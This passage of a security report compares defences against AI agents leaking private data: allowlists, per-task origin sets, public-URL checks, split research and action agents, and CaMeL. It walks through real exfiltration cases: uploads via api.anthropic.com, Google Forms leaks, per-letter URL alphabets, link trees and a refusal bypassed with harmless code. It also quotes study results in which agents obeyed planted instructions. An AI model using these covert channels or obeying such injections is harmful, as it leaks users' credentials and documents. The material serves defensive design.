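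OpenAI gives an example of an attack these settings are meant to stop. A user asks Codex to fix a bug described in a GitHub issue, and the description includes an instruction to run a script that sends the latest commit, a saved change to the code, to httpbin.org in a POST request. The preset list would block the request because httpbin.org is not on it. If the user had allowed all domains but only read methods, the proxy would still block the request because POST is a write method. However, an attacker who expected the method limit could put the stolen text in the address of a GET request to their own domain, so the limit is useful alongside a list of domains but cannot replace it.

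OpenAI offers the preset because finding the right domains can take trial and error. In *Codex agent internet access*, Willison called the default and the method limit sensible. However, he counted 71 domains on the preset and warned that any of them might provide a way to get data out. The current preset includes github.com, google.com and azure.com, which are large sites with many functions besides downloading packages.

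When Codex runs on a user's own computer, network access is also off by default, but turning it on does not activate the proxy that enforces the list. Until the user enables the proxy separately, Codex can contact any site. Web search has its own setting and returns stored results by default. A developer can therefore let the agent look up documentation without giving its commands network access, although OpenAI still advises treating the search results as untrusted.

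### Lists drawn up for each task

A fixed list suits an agent that does the same job every day. It works poorly for a browser assistant that orders groceries today and fills in a tax form tomorrow, because a list long enough for both would give each task access to sites it doesn't need. Google's Chrome team designed its browsing agent to use a new list for each task. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) calls these lists Agent Origin Sets. An origin is roughly what the browser treats as one website.

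Suppose the user asks the agent to collect ingredients from a recipe site and fill a basket at an online grocer. The recipe site is a read-only origin, where the agent may read but not click or type. The grocer is a read-writable origin, where it may do both. The user's email is in neither set of origins, so a malicious instruction in the recipe to open the inbox should fail. Chrome also keeps the agent from seeing embedded content, such as an advertisement, that comes from an origin outside the sets.

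When the agent tries to visit a new site, a second model determines whether the site is relevant. Google gives this model only a description of the proposed action, without any text from web pages, so injected instructions cannot reach it directly. Chrome also requires any URL the agent writes to be known and public. Some engineers would use this rule in place of a domain list.

The browser enforces the sets of allowed sites with ordinary software, but a model chooses what goes into them, so the protection is not fully deterministic. An attacker who controls the agent could have it propose a site that looks relevant. Data can also leave through a site that belongs in the set. If a grocer's site publishes customer reviews, an injected instruction might get the agent to post private details in one.

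Google's first version was simpler than the design and tracked only the read-writable set. Parker says the team needed to see how the restrictions affected real tasks before tuning them. He reports no attack success rate, though Google offers up to $20,000 to anyone who demonstrates a breach of these boundaries.

In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025), the founder of FillApp, argues that developers should build specialised browsing agents with limits set in code, rather than general-purpose ones. He draws on a year of running a browser agent on real work, and considers even a 1% chance of a successful attack too high for an agent that can reach a user's bank and email. A fixed list of allowed domains is practical for a specialised agent because its job hardly changes, but a user may need several such agents to replace one general assistant.

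### The Silent Egress experiment

In *Silent Egress* (2026), Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay measured how an allowlist compares with instructions to the model. They built an agent that summarises web pages, using Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and put sensitive data in its context, such as an API key (a password for software). They then gave it pages containing instructions to send that data to a server they controlled, supposedly as a connectivity check. Everything ran locally, so they could count the requests that left the agent instead of judging from its answers.

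The researchers placed the instructions in the page's title, its description for search engines, its body or its link text. They delivered the page directly or through redirects, and asked for the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. In 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%), at least one request reached the researchers' server. No requests reached it in another 120 runs with harmless pages. The agent's final answer looked innocent in 95% of the successful attacks, so anyone checking only the answers would have missed nearly all of them.

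Next, the researchers tested different defences against one of the combinations that had always succeeded, with the instructions in the body of the page and the secret sent whole. They ran each condition 30 times.

| Defence | Agent tried to send data | Request reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| System prompt telling the model never to follow instructions from web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
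| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| System prompt and tags together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" and "token" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking strings | 0% | 0% |
| All of these | 0% | 0% |

With the allowlist in place, the agent tried to send the data in every run, and the software refused every time.

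The other zeros are harder to interpret. When the filter for random-looking strings was on, the agent never tried to send anything, so the filter had nothing to block. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids such strings when the filter is active, but they do not explain how the model could detect the filter. The filter for suspicious addresses blocked any path containing "collect", a word from the researchers' own example of an attack, but a real attacker could pick another word.

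The allowlist's perfect score confirms only that the software refused an unlisted domain. The list contained four domains, and the attacker's was evil-collector.net, which no sensible list would include. The score gives no information about attackers who send data through a listed domain, and the researchers didn't test leaks through hostname lookups.

The failure rates for the system prompt and the tags come from tests of a single model with seven billion parameters. Lan and colleagues deliberately made the attack easy by leaving the secret in plain view and keeping the basic system prompt minimal. They argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they use tools more reliably and follow instructions more closely, but they did not test any.

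A stronger model's resistance to injections is of little use when the user unknowingly supplies the malicious prompt. *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code such a prompt. The prompt included routine setup steps along with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the user, so Claude had little reason to suspect an attack. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would work in this case, such as blocking the outbound request and keeping the credentials out of reach.

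### When a listed site accepts data from anyone

The main weakness of an allowlist is that a reputable site may let anyone store data on it. In January 2026, Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the user's own. That code could contact only a short list of domains. Two days after the release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed a way around this restriction.

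In the demonstration, the user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property files and uploads a Word document disguised as a skill. The document contains an injection in white, one-point type. When the user asks for an analysis of the files, the injection causes Claude to upload the largest one to api.anthropic.com, the domain software uses to access Anthropic's services. The injection also supplies the attacker's API key, so the file goes to the attacker's account. The file contains financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers, and Cowork never asks the user for approval.

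PromptArmor carried out this attack on Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but in a different test it got the more resistant Opus 4.5 to leak customer records the same way. PromptArmor does not say how many attempts either attack took.

Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* had already described the flaw publicly in October 2025, in the tool that runs code for Claude's chat assistant. The tool's default setting was called "Package managers only", yet the first domain on its list was api.anthropic.com. Johann Rehberger, who found the flaw, could steal up to 30 megabytes at a time. Claude often refused his instructions because they contained a visible API key, until he mixed in harmless code, such as a line that prints "Hello, world". Anthropic closed his report as out of scope within an hour, but acknowledged a few days later that it should not have.

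Anthropic has since written that it used to think of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, and that "capability grant" would be a better description. Allowing api.anthropic.com also allowed everything that anyone can do there, including uploading files to a stranger's account. The virtual machine worked as intended, since Claude never contacted an unlisted domain.

A read-only rule would probably have stopped the Cowork upload, but not a similar attack on the email application Superhuman. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, also from January 2026, describes a user who asks the AI assistant to summarise recent mail. One message, which the user does not have to open, contains injected instructions for the assistant to copy the other emails into a web address and display that address as an image. Superhuman allowed its pages to load images only from certain sites, but these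 included docs.google.com.

That domain also hosts Google Forms, which accepts answers written into a link. When the user's browser tried to load the image, it submitted the emails to the attacker's form. Willison (2026), in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, identified the root cause as the rule that allowed images from this domain, because Google Forms saves data sent in a GET request. Browsers use GET to read pages, so limiting requests to read methods does not block these submissions.

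PromptArmor obtained the full text of several emails in one response and parts of more than 40 in another. Superhuman switched off the vulnerable features on the next working day. Months later, in May 2026, PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* reported that a malicious email could use the same trick to get Codex to send other emails to a Google form. OpenAI has fixed that flaw.

Many commonly listed domains have functions like these. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) gives several examples.

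| Listed domain | How an attacker could receive data through it |
|---|---|
| npmjs.com, a registry of JavaScript packages | The agent publishes a package that contains the data. |
| github.com | The agent uploads the data to a public project or a shared snippet. |
| docs.google.com | The agent submits the data to the attacker's form. |
| *.amazonaws.com | The agent contacts storage that the attacker has rented from Amazon. |

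A read-only rule would stop the agent from publishing a package or uploading to GitHub, because both require write requests, but it would not protect the other two. The wildcard is especially risky because any Amazon customer can set up a resource under the same parent domain, so the list barely restricts an attacker who opens an account.

Sites where the public can post content can also deliver a prompt injection. Docker's *Policies*, part of the documentation for its agent sandboxes, warns that allowing github.com gives the agent access to anything users have posted there. PromptArmor adds that an attacker could use the site to send further instructions to an agent they already control.

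Redirects can also bypass the list, because some trusted sites forward a visitor to whatever address appears in a link. Software that checks only the original address will miss the final destination, but a proxy that checks every redirect can block this. Lan and colleagues point out that attackers can also break into a listed site or take over one of its abandoned subdomains, without needing a redirect. A listed service that fetches pages on request poses a similar problem, because it requests them from its own servers and those requests never pass through the company's proxy.

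### Narrowing what the agent can do on a listed site

Anthropic fixed Cowork by restricting which account the agent could use. A proxy inside the virtual machine now intercepts traffic to api.anthropic.com and passes only requests that carry the token issued to that machine, so an attacker's key no longer works. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf. Anthropic put the proxy inside the machine because its servers cannot tell Cowork's requests from other customers' requests. In his original report, Rehberger had recommended tying the sandbox to the user's own account.

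This works well when the agent signs in to a service through an account the company controls. It would not have helped Superhuman, because the attacker's form accepted answers without checking who submitted them. In that case, it is better to allow less of the site. PromptArmor advises companies to list the exact host they need instead of a wildcard, and a proxy that can read full URLs could allow documents on docs.google.com while blocking forms. Someone then has to update those rules as the site changes.

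A company can also inspect what the agent sends, although an attacker can disguise it. When Lan and colleagues had the agent send the secret in four pieces, the first request contained recognisable sensitive data in 26.3% of runs, down from 96.7% when it sent the secret whole. The paper gives a figure of 15.8% for the first three requests, which cannot be right under its own definition, since checking more requests cannot reveal less. Fragments are still hard to detect, because four characters of a key can look like ordinary traffic. Splitting the secret also made the attack less reliable. At least one request got through in 185 of 240 runs, compared with 238 of 240 when the agent sent the secret whole, and the researchers do not report how often all four pieces arrived. They suggest looking for patterns across several requests and limiting how many an agent can make in a session.

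Keeping the list short helps against all these attacks, and traffic logs can show which domains a task uses. Docker's sandboxes log the hosts that agents contacted and the requests that the policy blocked. According to GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025), Copilot adds a warning to its proposed code change when the firewall blocks a request, and the team can then decide whether to allow the domain. A company could run an agent on typical tasks with harmless data, review the log, and allow only the domains that the work required. A person still has to do this review, since the log will include any unnecessary or malicious site that the agent tried to reach.

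A good list also reduces how often the agent interrupts the user. Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests, and requests fell by 84% after Anthropic introduced a sandbox that denies network access by default. NVIDIA would still let users approve unlisted connections, but only one at a time, and it recommends a company-wide list of forbidden sites that no user can override.

Logs are most useful for repetitive work, such as a nightly software build that contacts the same few registries each time. They are much less useful for open-ended research, where the answer may be on a site the agent has never visited.

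## The case for allowing only addresses already public

Open-ended research needs sites that nobody could have listed in advance. A public-address check leaves most of the web open for this research and refuses only addresses that might contain private data. The software lets the system fetch a web address only if that exact address appears in a source outside the conversation. In the attack on the hotel summary, the model built a new address from the customer's name and the invoice total. No search engine could have a record of that address, so the check would refuse it. The system could still read the hotel page itself, which is public.

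### OpenAI's index of public addresses

OpenAI described its version of the check on 28 January 2026. The company runs a crawler, a program that discovers public pages much as a search engine does. The crawler has no access to conversations, accounts or personal data, so an address in its index is unlikely to contain anything from a user's chat. Before ChatGPT fetches an address automatically, the software looks for that exact address in the index. If it finds a match, ChatGPT loads the page or image. If not, the software either has the model try another website or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation. The user can then read the address and decide whether to open it.

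OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites and decided it would not be enough. Trusted sites can redirect visitors elsewhere, and people use far more of the web than a few well-known sites. A strict list would also produce frequent false alarms, which can train users to click through warnings. OpenAI wanted to judge the specific address rather than the site's reputation.

The Superhuman attack sent emails out through a trusted site. A check on the exact address would have blocked the request, because no crawler could have seen an address containing the emails' text.

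The check would not have stopped the theft from Claude Cowork, because the agent uploaded a file in the body of a write request to an ordinary address. OpenAI claims to prevent only quiet leaks through the address itself. A system that can also send files or fill in forms needs a separate control on those actions.

The check also depends on how much of the web the crawler has found. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Can Draw On More Pages After A Cloudflare Pilot* reports that a project with Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, helped OpenAI index hundreds of millions of new pages using only about 1% of Cloudflare's network. The companies' examples of pages worth finding include a washing machine manual and the latest passport fees, the kind of thing people ask an assistant to look up. The companies do not say whether the safety check uses this index, but the project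 suggests that a crawler can miss a large number of public pages.

Some useful addresses may never be in any index. A timetable site might put the route and date into the address of each results page, and a crawler is unlikely to have tried that combination. The user then gets a warning, and OpenAI's worry that people click through warnings applies to its own check too.

OpenAI's post gives no attack success rate, but *The Framing Gap* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. It tested whether planted text could get an agent to disclose a secret it had been told to protect. The attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time against a model reached through OpenAI's developer interface, but in none of 48 valid trials against ChatGPT. The researchers could not see inside ChatGPT and do not attribute the difference to any particular defence. Zero successes in 48 trials is also compatible with a true success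 rate of up to about 6%.

### Anthropic's rule for fetching pages

Claude reads web pages with a tool called web_fetch. Under Anthropic's rule, Claude may open an address only if the user typed it or Anthropic's search tool returned it. The software keeps track of where each address came from, so the rule doesn't need a crawler. Until July 2026, Claude could also open links in pages it had already fetched.

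Like OpenAI's check, the rule prevents the model from adding a secret to an address. Willison (2026) had been impressed by the design because it deterministically blocks requests to such addresses, even if a prompt injection leads Claude to attempt them.

Anthropic was more cautious. When it released the tool to developers in September 2025, the documentation recommended using it only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data, as Willison noted in *Claude API*. The ban on constructing addresses was meant to "minimize exfiltration risks", so Anthropic did not present it as a reason to combine private data with untrusted pages.

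The two rules differ most when a page is public but obscure. If the user types its address, web_fetch can open it even if no crawler has found it. ChatGPT seems to make the same exception. Johann Rehberger, who found the leak through api.anthropic.com, believes ChatGPT treats an address in the user's message as safe for the rest of the chat.

The exception is reasonable when a user types one address. It is riskier when the user pastes in a long email, which may contain dozens of links they have never looked at. A developer has to decide whether those links count as the user's own.

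### ZombieAgent

A model that cannot write its own addresses can still choose which permitted address to open, and the website's owner can see that choice in the server's log. The security company Radware used this method to steal data from ChatGPT.

After an earlier attack called ShadowLeak, OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from modifying addresses, so it could open them only exactly as it received them. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how its researcher Zvika Babo got around this:

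1. The attacker sends the user an email containing a ready-made address for each letter and digit, and one for a space.
2. The user later asks ChatGPT to do something with their mailbox. ChatGPT reads the email and follows the instructions hidden in it.
3. ChatGPT finds the information the attacker wants and opens the matching addresses one by one to spell it out.
4. The attacker reads the sequence in the server's log.

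ChatGPT did not break OpenAI's rule, because it never changed an address. The requests also came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own network would not have seen them.

Even a small leak of this kind can help an attack spread. In another version, ChatGPT sent email addresses from the user's inbox to the attacker's server, which then emailed the same instructions to each address.

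Babo reported the problem on 26 September 2025 and sent an improved attack three days later. Radware, which sells protection for AI agents, gives that version a success rate of 100% but doesn't say how many times it tried. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, and Radware (2026) announced it on 8 January. According to the press report *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link is in a public index or the user supplied it.

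The fix makes the attack harder to prepare, because a crawler has to find the attacker's pages first, but it doesn't make the attack impossible. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger says that anyone with a fairly large website probably has 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit. He described the trick in 2023, and he says OpenAI acknowledges it in its paper on the check, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*.

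### How much a choice of pages can reveal

If the model can choose among N permitted pages and the attacker sees which one it opens, each fetch leaks at most log₂(N) bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. With 36 pages, that is log₂(36) ≈ 5.17 bits, enough to identify one letter or digit.

A random 20-character secret drawn from 36 symbols contains 20 × 5.17 ≈ 103.4 bits, so 20 fetches can convey it. With 1,024 pages to choose from, each fetch carries 10 bits, so 11 fetches are enough. The table also shows a six-digit login code, which contains about 19.9 bits.

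| Pages the attacker can use | Bits per fetch | Fetches for a 20-character secret | Fetches for a six-digit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 104 | 20 |
| 36 | 5.17 | 20 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 11 | 2 |
| 1,679,616 | 20.7 | 5 | 1 |

These figures are the best an attacker could do if the model makes no mistakes. Long sequences give the model more chances to go wrong or refuse, and the attack became less reliable when Lan and colleagues split a secret across several requests.

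Allowing only public addresses protects long documents much better than short secrets. If each page fetched stands for one character, leaking a 60,000-character contract would take 60,000 fetches, and somebody would probably notice. A password would take only a few dozen, and a single fetch can reveal whether a company plans to bid for a rival. A filter that inspects each request would miss these leaks, because every address is public and none contains any part of the secret.

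Rehberger suggests two ways to reduce the leak. The software could refuse to visit the same address twice in a session, or it could store each page for a few minutes and use the stored copy for repeat visits. Either would disrupt the simplest version of the attack, in which the model visits one page per letter. If the model tried to spell "anna", the attacker would see only "an".

A more careful attacker would lose much less. Fetching 20 different pages out of 36, in a chosen order, can convey log₂(36 × 35 × … × 17) ≈ 93.8 bits. A 20-character secret needs 103.4, and 23 fetches are enough to convey it. However, this requires a complicated code that a model might easily get wrong. A simpler method uses a separate page for each character in each position, as Radware did to keep the characters in order. The secret then needs 720 pages, and the model never visits any of them twice. With 1,024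 pages, the ban makes almost no difference, and 11 fetches are still enough.

The ban is more effective if the requests arrive out of order, which Rehberger says can happen. With 36 pages and no way to tell the order, the attacker learns only which pages the model opened, which is at most 36 bits, or about seven characters. Using separate pages for each character position also solves this problem for the attacker.

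Capping the number of fetches limits the leak more firmly. With k fetches, at most about k × log₂(N) bits can leak. An early example in Anthropic's documentation set the cap at five, which allows 25.8 bits with 36 pages and 50 bits with 1,024. To get the whole 20-character secret out in five fetches, the attacker would need about 1.7 million indexed pages, one for every possible group of four characters.

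However, a cap of five fetches still allows an agent to leak a six-digit code, and it is too low for serious research. An agent that may read 100 pages for a report could leak 100 characters using the 36-page alphabet. The cap also has to apply across conversations. Radware planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it leak data each time the user sent a message, so an attacker could collect the rest of a secret in later chats.

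### Ayush Paul's attack on web_fetch

So far, the attacker has had to work with a fixed set of pages. Ayush Paul's attack on Claude avoided that limit by using the third source of permitted addresses, links in pages that Claude had fetched. Whoever wrote such a page could permit as many new addresses as they liked by linking to them.

Paul (2026) reports in *The Memory Heist* that web_fetch refused when he asked Claude to visit an address on his server containing his name. He then put up a page with a link for each letter. Each link led to a page with more links, whose addresses were one letter longer, and his server generated these pages as Claude requested them. Claude spelled out "ayush-paul" in ten steps.

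Each of the ten steps offered 27 choices (26 letters and a hyphen), so together they conveyed about 47.5 bits. A ban on repeat visits would not have helped, because every address was new. The order in which the requests arrived would not have mattered either, because the last address contained the full name.

In that test, Paul asked Claude to follow the links. A real attacker would have to persuade Claude without the user's help, and this proved harder. Claude resisted several simple injections and was suspicious of a page that imitated a loyalty scheme, but it cooperated when Paul disguised the site as a coffee shop behind a Cloudflare security check. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) notes that a home town, one of the details he obtained, can help someone answer security questions.

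Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem, and it paid him no reward. It then removed web_fetch's ability to follow links in the pages it fetches. This closes the route Paul used, but Claude can no longer go from a manual's contents page to its chapters unless the user supplies their addresses or a search returns them. An attacker whose pages appear in search results could in principle still build an alphabet from them, although Claude would have to find each page by searching.

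A check against OpenAI's index would probably have blocked most of Paul's pages, since his server created them on request. A crawler could have followed the links earlier, but with 27 choices at each of ten steps, the last step alone has about 206 trillion addresses. An attacker facing that check would do better with a small set of ordinary pages already in the index.

### Hostile pages and other exits

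The public-address check does not make a page's content trustworthy. An address is in the index because a crawler found it, and crawlers find malicious pages too. A page can also change after the crawler's visit, or show one text to a crawler and another to an AI assistant, as Paul's did.

OpenAI says its check that an address is already public does not guarantee that the page is free of misleading or harmful instructions, and it treats the check as one layer of defense among several. A prompt injection can do harm even without sending data out. In one test, Radware altered medical history stored in ChatGPT's memory, which led to harmful medical advice.

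Data can also leave through programs that the check doesn't cover. Less than a month after its post, OpenAI patched a flaw that let ChatGPT leak data through domain lookups, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI patches flaw allowing silent data leakage from ChatGPT conversations*. The link previews that PromptArmor tested are another example, because the messaging app fetches the address and may not check it against the AI provider's index.

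Even within one company, developers have to remember to apply the check to every feature that loads an address. Embrace The Red reports that OpenAI's first protection, introduced in December 2023, was missing from its macOS and iOS apps. Rehberger considers the check a significant improvement but "not a silver bullet". He dates the newer protections to around August 2025, but Radware's attack worked that September, so they apparently did not yet cover links in emails.

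An agent limited to public addresses could still leak data through its choice of pages. Cached browsing would close that leak. With live browsing, a company could combine the public-address check with a domain allowlist. An attacker would then need a set of indexed pages on an allowed site and some way to see which of them the agent had opened.

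## The case for separating research from action

Removing web access, listing domains and checking addresses all limit where an AI system can go. An alternative is to allow live browsing but limit which part of the system may use it. Supporters of this approach split a workflow into a research step, which reads untrusted material, and an action step, which holds private data or can make changes. The research step can browse the whole web because it has little worth stealing, and the action step never reads a web page. Meta's Rule of Two allows this kind of split.

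Suppose an analyst at an investment bank is helping a client prepare a takeover bid for Harrow Pumps, a fictional manufacturer. The analyst's AI system has to look up Harrow's latest results and then update a confidential valuation spreadsheet, which also records the highest price the client will pay. If one agent does both tasks, a comment planted under a trade magazine's article could get it to read that price and send it to an attacker by requesting a web address that contains it. The job can be split in several ways, which differ mainly in what can pass from the web pages to the spreadsheet.

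### Two agents and a form

The simplest design uses two agents that share nothing except a short form.

1. The analyst writes a list of questions about Harrow. The research agent receives the questions and a browser, but no access to the bank's files, email or passwords.
2. It searches and reads whatever it likes, then fills in four fields: annual revenue, net debt, the date of the next results, and the risk that regulators will block the deal (low, medium or high).
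3. Ordinary software checks the form. It accepts a number only within a set range, a date only if it is a real date, and a choice only if it is on the list. It discards everything else and shuts the research agent down.
4. The valuation agent, which has the spreadsheet but no web access, receives the four values and updates the valuation.

An injection can still take over the research agent, but that agent has no spreadsheet to read.

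The format in which the research agent passes on its findings is as important as the separation between agents. If it handed over a written summary, a web page containing injected instructions could get it to end the summary with an instruction to copy the client's maximum price into a calendar entry that outsiders can see. The valuation agent would receive that instruction in the same block of text as the revenue figure and might follow it. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, warned developers about this kind of chaining because a model that reads a malicious prompt can reproduce it, or a modified version, in its output.

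Typed fields leave very little room for an instruction. If revenue and net debt are whole numbers of millions between 0 and 10,000, each can carry at most log₂(10,001) ≈ 13.3 bits. A date within the next year carries 8.5 bits, and a choice of three carries 1.6. The whole form holds less than 37 bits, or under five characters of text at eight bits each. The valuation agent also has no reason to decode a revenue figure as a message. The range limits are necessary because a number of unlimited length could encode a whole paragraph.

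Developers can easily reopen the security gap by adding a convenient field, such as the web address where each figure was found. The analyst will want to know the source, but a web address is free text and can contain a sentence that the valuation agent would read. The software could store the address for the analyst and give the valuation agent only a reference number.

### False figures

Typed fields keep out instructions but not false information. If a page gives Harrow's revenue as £612 million when the true figure is £412 million, the field accepts the wrong figure because it is a number, and it passes to the valuation agent.

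Suppose the bank values Harrow at 1.5 times revenue, minus £90 million of debt. The true revenue figure gives a valuation of £528 million and the false one gives £828 million, so the client might overpay by up to £300 million. The software could compare the new revenue figure with last year's £398 million and reject any change of more than 25%. That would catch the false figure of £612 million, but an attacker who guessed the limit could publish £490 million instead, which would pass the check and add £117 million to the valuation.

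This attack doesn't need a prompt injection. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, lists malicious data as a separate kind of attack and gives attacker-supplied financial values as an example. A human analyst could also copy a false number from a website, and the remedies are the usual ones in finance, such as taking revenue from the company's official filing and having a second person check it. Separating the agents does help in one way, because a reviewer checks four values instead of a long transcript.

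### What the searches reveal

The research agent doesn't have the client's maximum price, but it needs the name of the company to research. In a takeover, that name may be the most valuable secret. If the agent searches for Harrow's "change of control" clauses, which set out what happens to its contracts if someone buys it, the search provider can infer a good deal about why the bank is asking. Harrow's website might also log a series of requests from the bank's network in the weeks before a bid.

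The research agent's questions can give away information even without an attacker, and an injection makes the leak worse. Because the agent can visit any address, an injected page could get it to send its entire list of questions to a stranger. The bank should therefore write those questions as if a competitor will read them. A question about Harrow's pension deficit gives away less than one about whether the deficit would rule out an offer at a particular price.

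If the valuation agent can ask the research agent follow-up questions, it may include confidential details to make its questions clearer. The handover is safer if data flows only from the research agent to the valuation agent, or if the analyst approves each question.

The bank could also hide Harrow among other companies. If the agent asks the same questions about Harrow and 19 similar manufacturers, an observer with no other information has a 5% chance of picking the right one. But this takes about 20 times as much research, and it stops working as soon as the agent asks extra questions about Harrow alone. Reading stored copies of pages would hide the visits from Harrow, but the search engine's operator would still see the searches. If the bank considers the name too sensitive for any search provider to see, it would have to buy a database and search it on its own machines, giving up live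 browsing for this part of the job.

### Willison's dual-model pattern

Two separate agents suit a job with one handover. A personal assistant moves back and forth between private data and untrusted text all day, and Willison designed his dual-model pattern for that kind of work. It has a privileged model, which takes the user's requests and can use tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. On the Harrow task it would work like this:

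1. The analyst asks for an update, and the controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for Harrow's results page. The controller fetches it and stores the text under a label, $VAR1, without showing the text to the privileged model.
3. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to find the revenue in $VAR1. The controller stores the answer as $VAR2.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to put $VAR2 in the revenue cell, and the controller does so.

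The privileged model directs the whole job without receiving any of the page's text. Unlike the design with two agents and a form, this pattern can handle free text, because the controller can store a summary as $VAR3 and display it to the analyst while the privileged model receives only the label. Willison makes an exception when the quarantined model chooses from a fixed set of categories, since the controller can check that the answer is one of them before passing it to the privileged model.

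He himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. It also treats whatever the user types as trusted, so an attacker can try to trick the user. For example, the analyst might see a summary with a false message that the bank's system requires the valuation to be pasted into a certain website.

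The pattern also has a flaw that Willison missed. Suppose the analyst asks the system to send the finished valuation to the client's lawyer, whose email address is on the law firm's website. The quarantined model reads the website and stores the address as $VAR4, and the privileged model has the controller send the file to $VAR4. If someone has planted an injection on that page, $VAR4 may contain the attacker's address. In that case, the system sends the valuation to the attacker even though it carries out the steps the analyst wanted in the right order.

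### Fixing the plan in advance

In the dual-model pattern, the privileged model can decide each step as it goes, whereas a plan-then-execute system writes the full list of steps before it reads any outside material. For the Harrow task, the steps might be to fetch the results page, extract the revenue, update the cell and stop. The software carries out only the steps on the list, so a hostile page cannot add a step that emails the spreadsheet.

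*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of protection. Control-flow integrity means an attacker can't change which actions the system takes or the rules for choosing between them. Data-flow security means an attacker can't change the values those actions use. A fixed plan provides only control-flow integrity. If the plan sends a file to an address taken from a web page, an attacker can still supply that address. A false revenue figure also still reaches the spreadsheet.

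### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds checks on the data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how this Google DeepMind system builds on his pattern. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of the Python programming language. For the Harrow task, the program might look roughly like this:

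```
results = fetch_page("Harrow Pumps annual results")
revenue = ask_quarantined("What was annual revenue?", results, type=Number)
update_cell("valuation", "revenue", revenue)

firm    = fetch_page("client's law firm")
address = ask_quarantined("Find the lawyer's email", firm, type=Email)
send_email(to=address, attachment="valuation")
```

A special interpreter runs the program one step at a time. It attaches tags called capabilities to every value to record where the value came from and who may read it. A value inherits the tags of anything used to produce it. Here *address* came from *firm*, which came from the open web, so the interpreter treats *address* as untrusted even though it looks like a valid email address.

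Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. The bank's policy might let the program write web data to the revenue cell but send confidential attachments only to recipients on an approved list. The program would then update the cell and stop before sending the email, and the analyst could approve or reject the address. This check catches the attack that gets past the dual-model pattern.

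The policy is essential. *The LLMbda Calculus*, a 2026 paper on the theory of such systems, reports reruns of CaMeL with the policy checks on and off. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. The paper also describes a task in which the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop to carry out any instructions in the file, which let an attacker's instructions back in. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

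The design also has a privacy benefit. The planning model needs to be capable, but a smaller model can do the reading. If a company ran the smaller model on its own machines, the provider of the planning model would see the analyst's request but none of the documents. This would only partly help the bank, because the request contains Harrow's name.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out three gaps in the original design. CaMeL trusts the user's first prompt, an attacker may still manipulate the output that the user reads, and an observer may learn private data from side channels, such as a program's running time. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that prompt injection is not fully solved, because people must write and update the policies, and users who face too many approval requests tend to stop reading them.

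### How much CaMeL costs

Most measurements of the usefulness lost with CaMeL come from AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks that researchers can run with or without injections. The results depend heavily on the model and the setup.

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL on 15 open models, most of them small. When there was no attack, CaMeL completed 24.9% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for an undefended agent. It used an average of 93,700 tokens per task, while the undefended agent used 28,000. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, 17 of them on a single small model, compared with 2,322 against the undefended agents.

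Much of the lost performance came from programs that would not run. With one model, 68% of attempts ended without a working program. CaMeL tries to repair a broken program up to ten times, which partly explains how many tokens it uses. Models that wrote better programs performed better. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, the share of tasks without a runnable program fell from 22.9% on the smallest model to 3.3% on the largest tested, so some of the performance loss should shrink as models improve.

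CaMeL has also scored badly in tests that weren't limited to small models. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, while the paper's own defence completed 59. *AgentSys* (2026) reports almost the same completion rate for CaMeL, 29.97%, and about 7.4 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. Both papers present rival defences, so their researchers had an interest in CaMeL performing poorly. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a smaller increase in tokens. On GPT-4o, the median task used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

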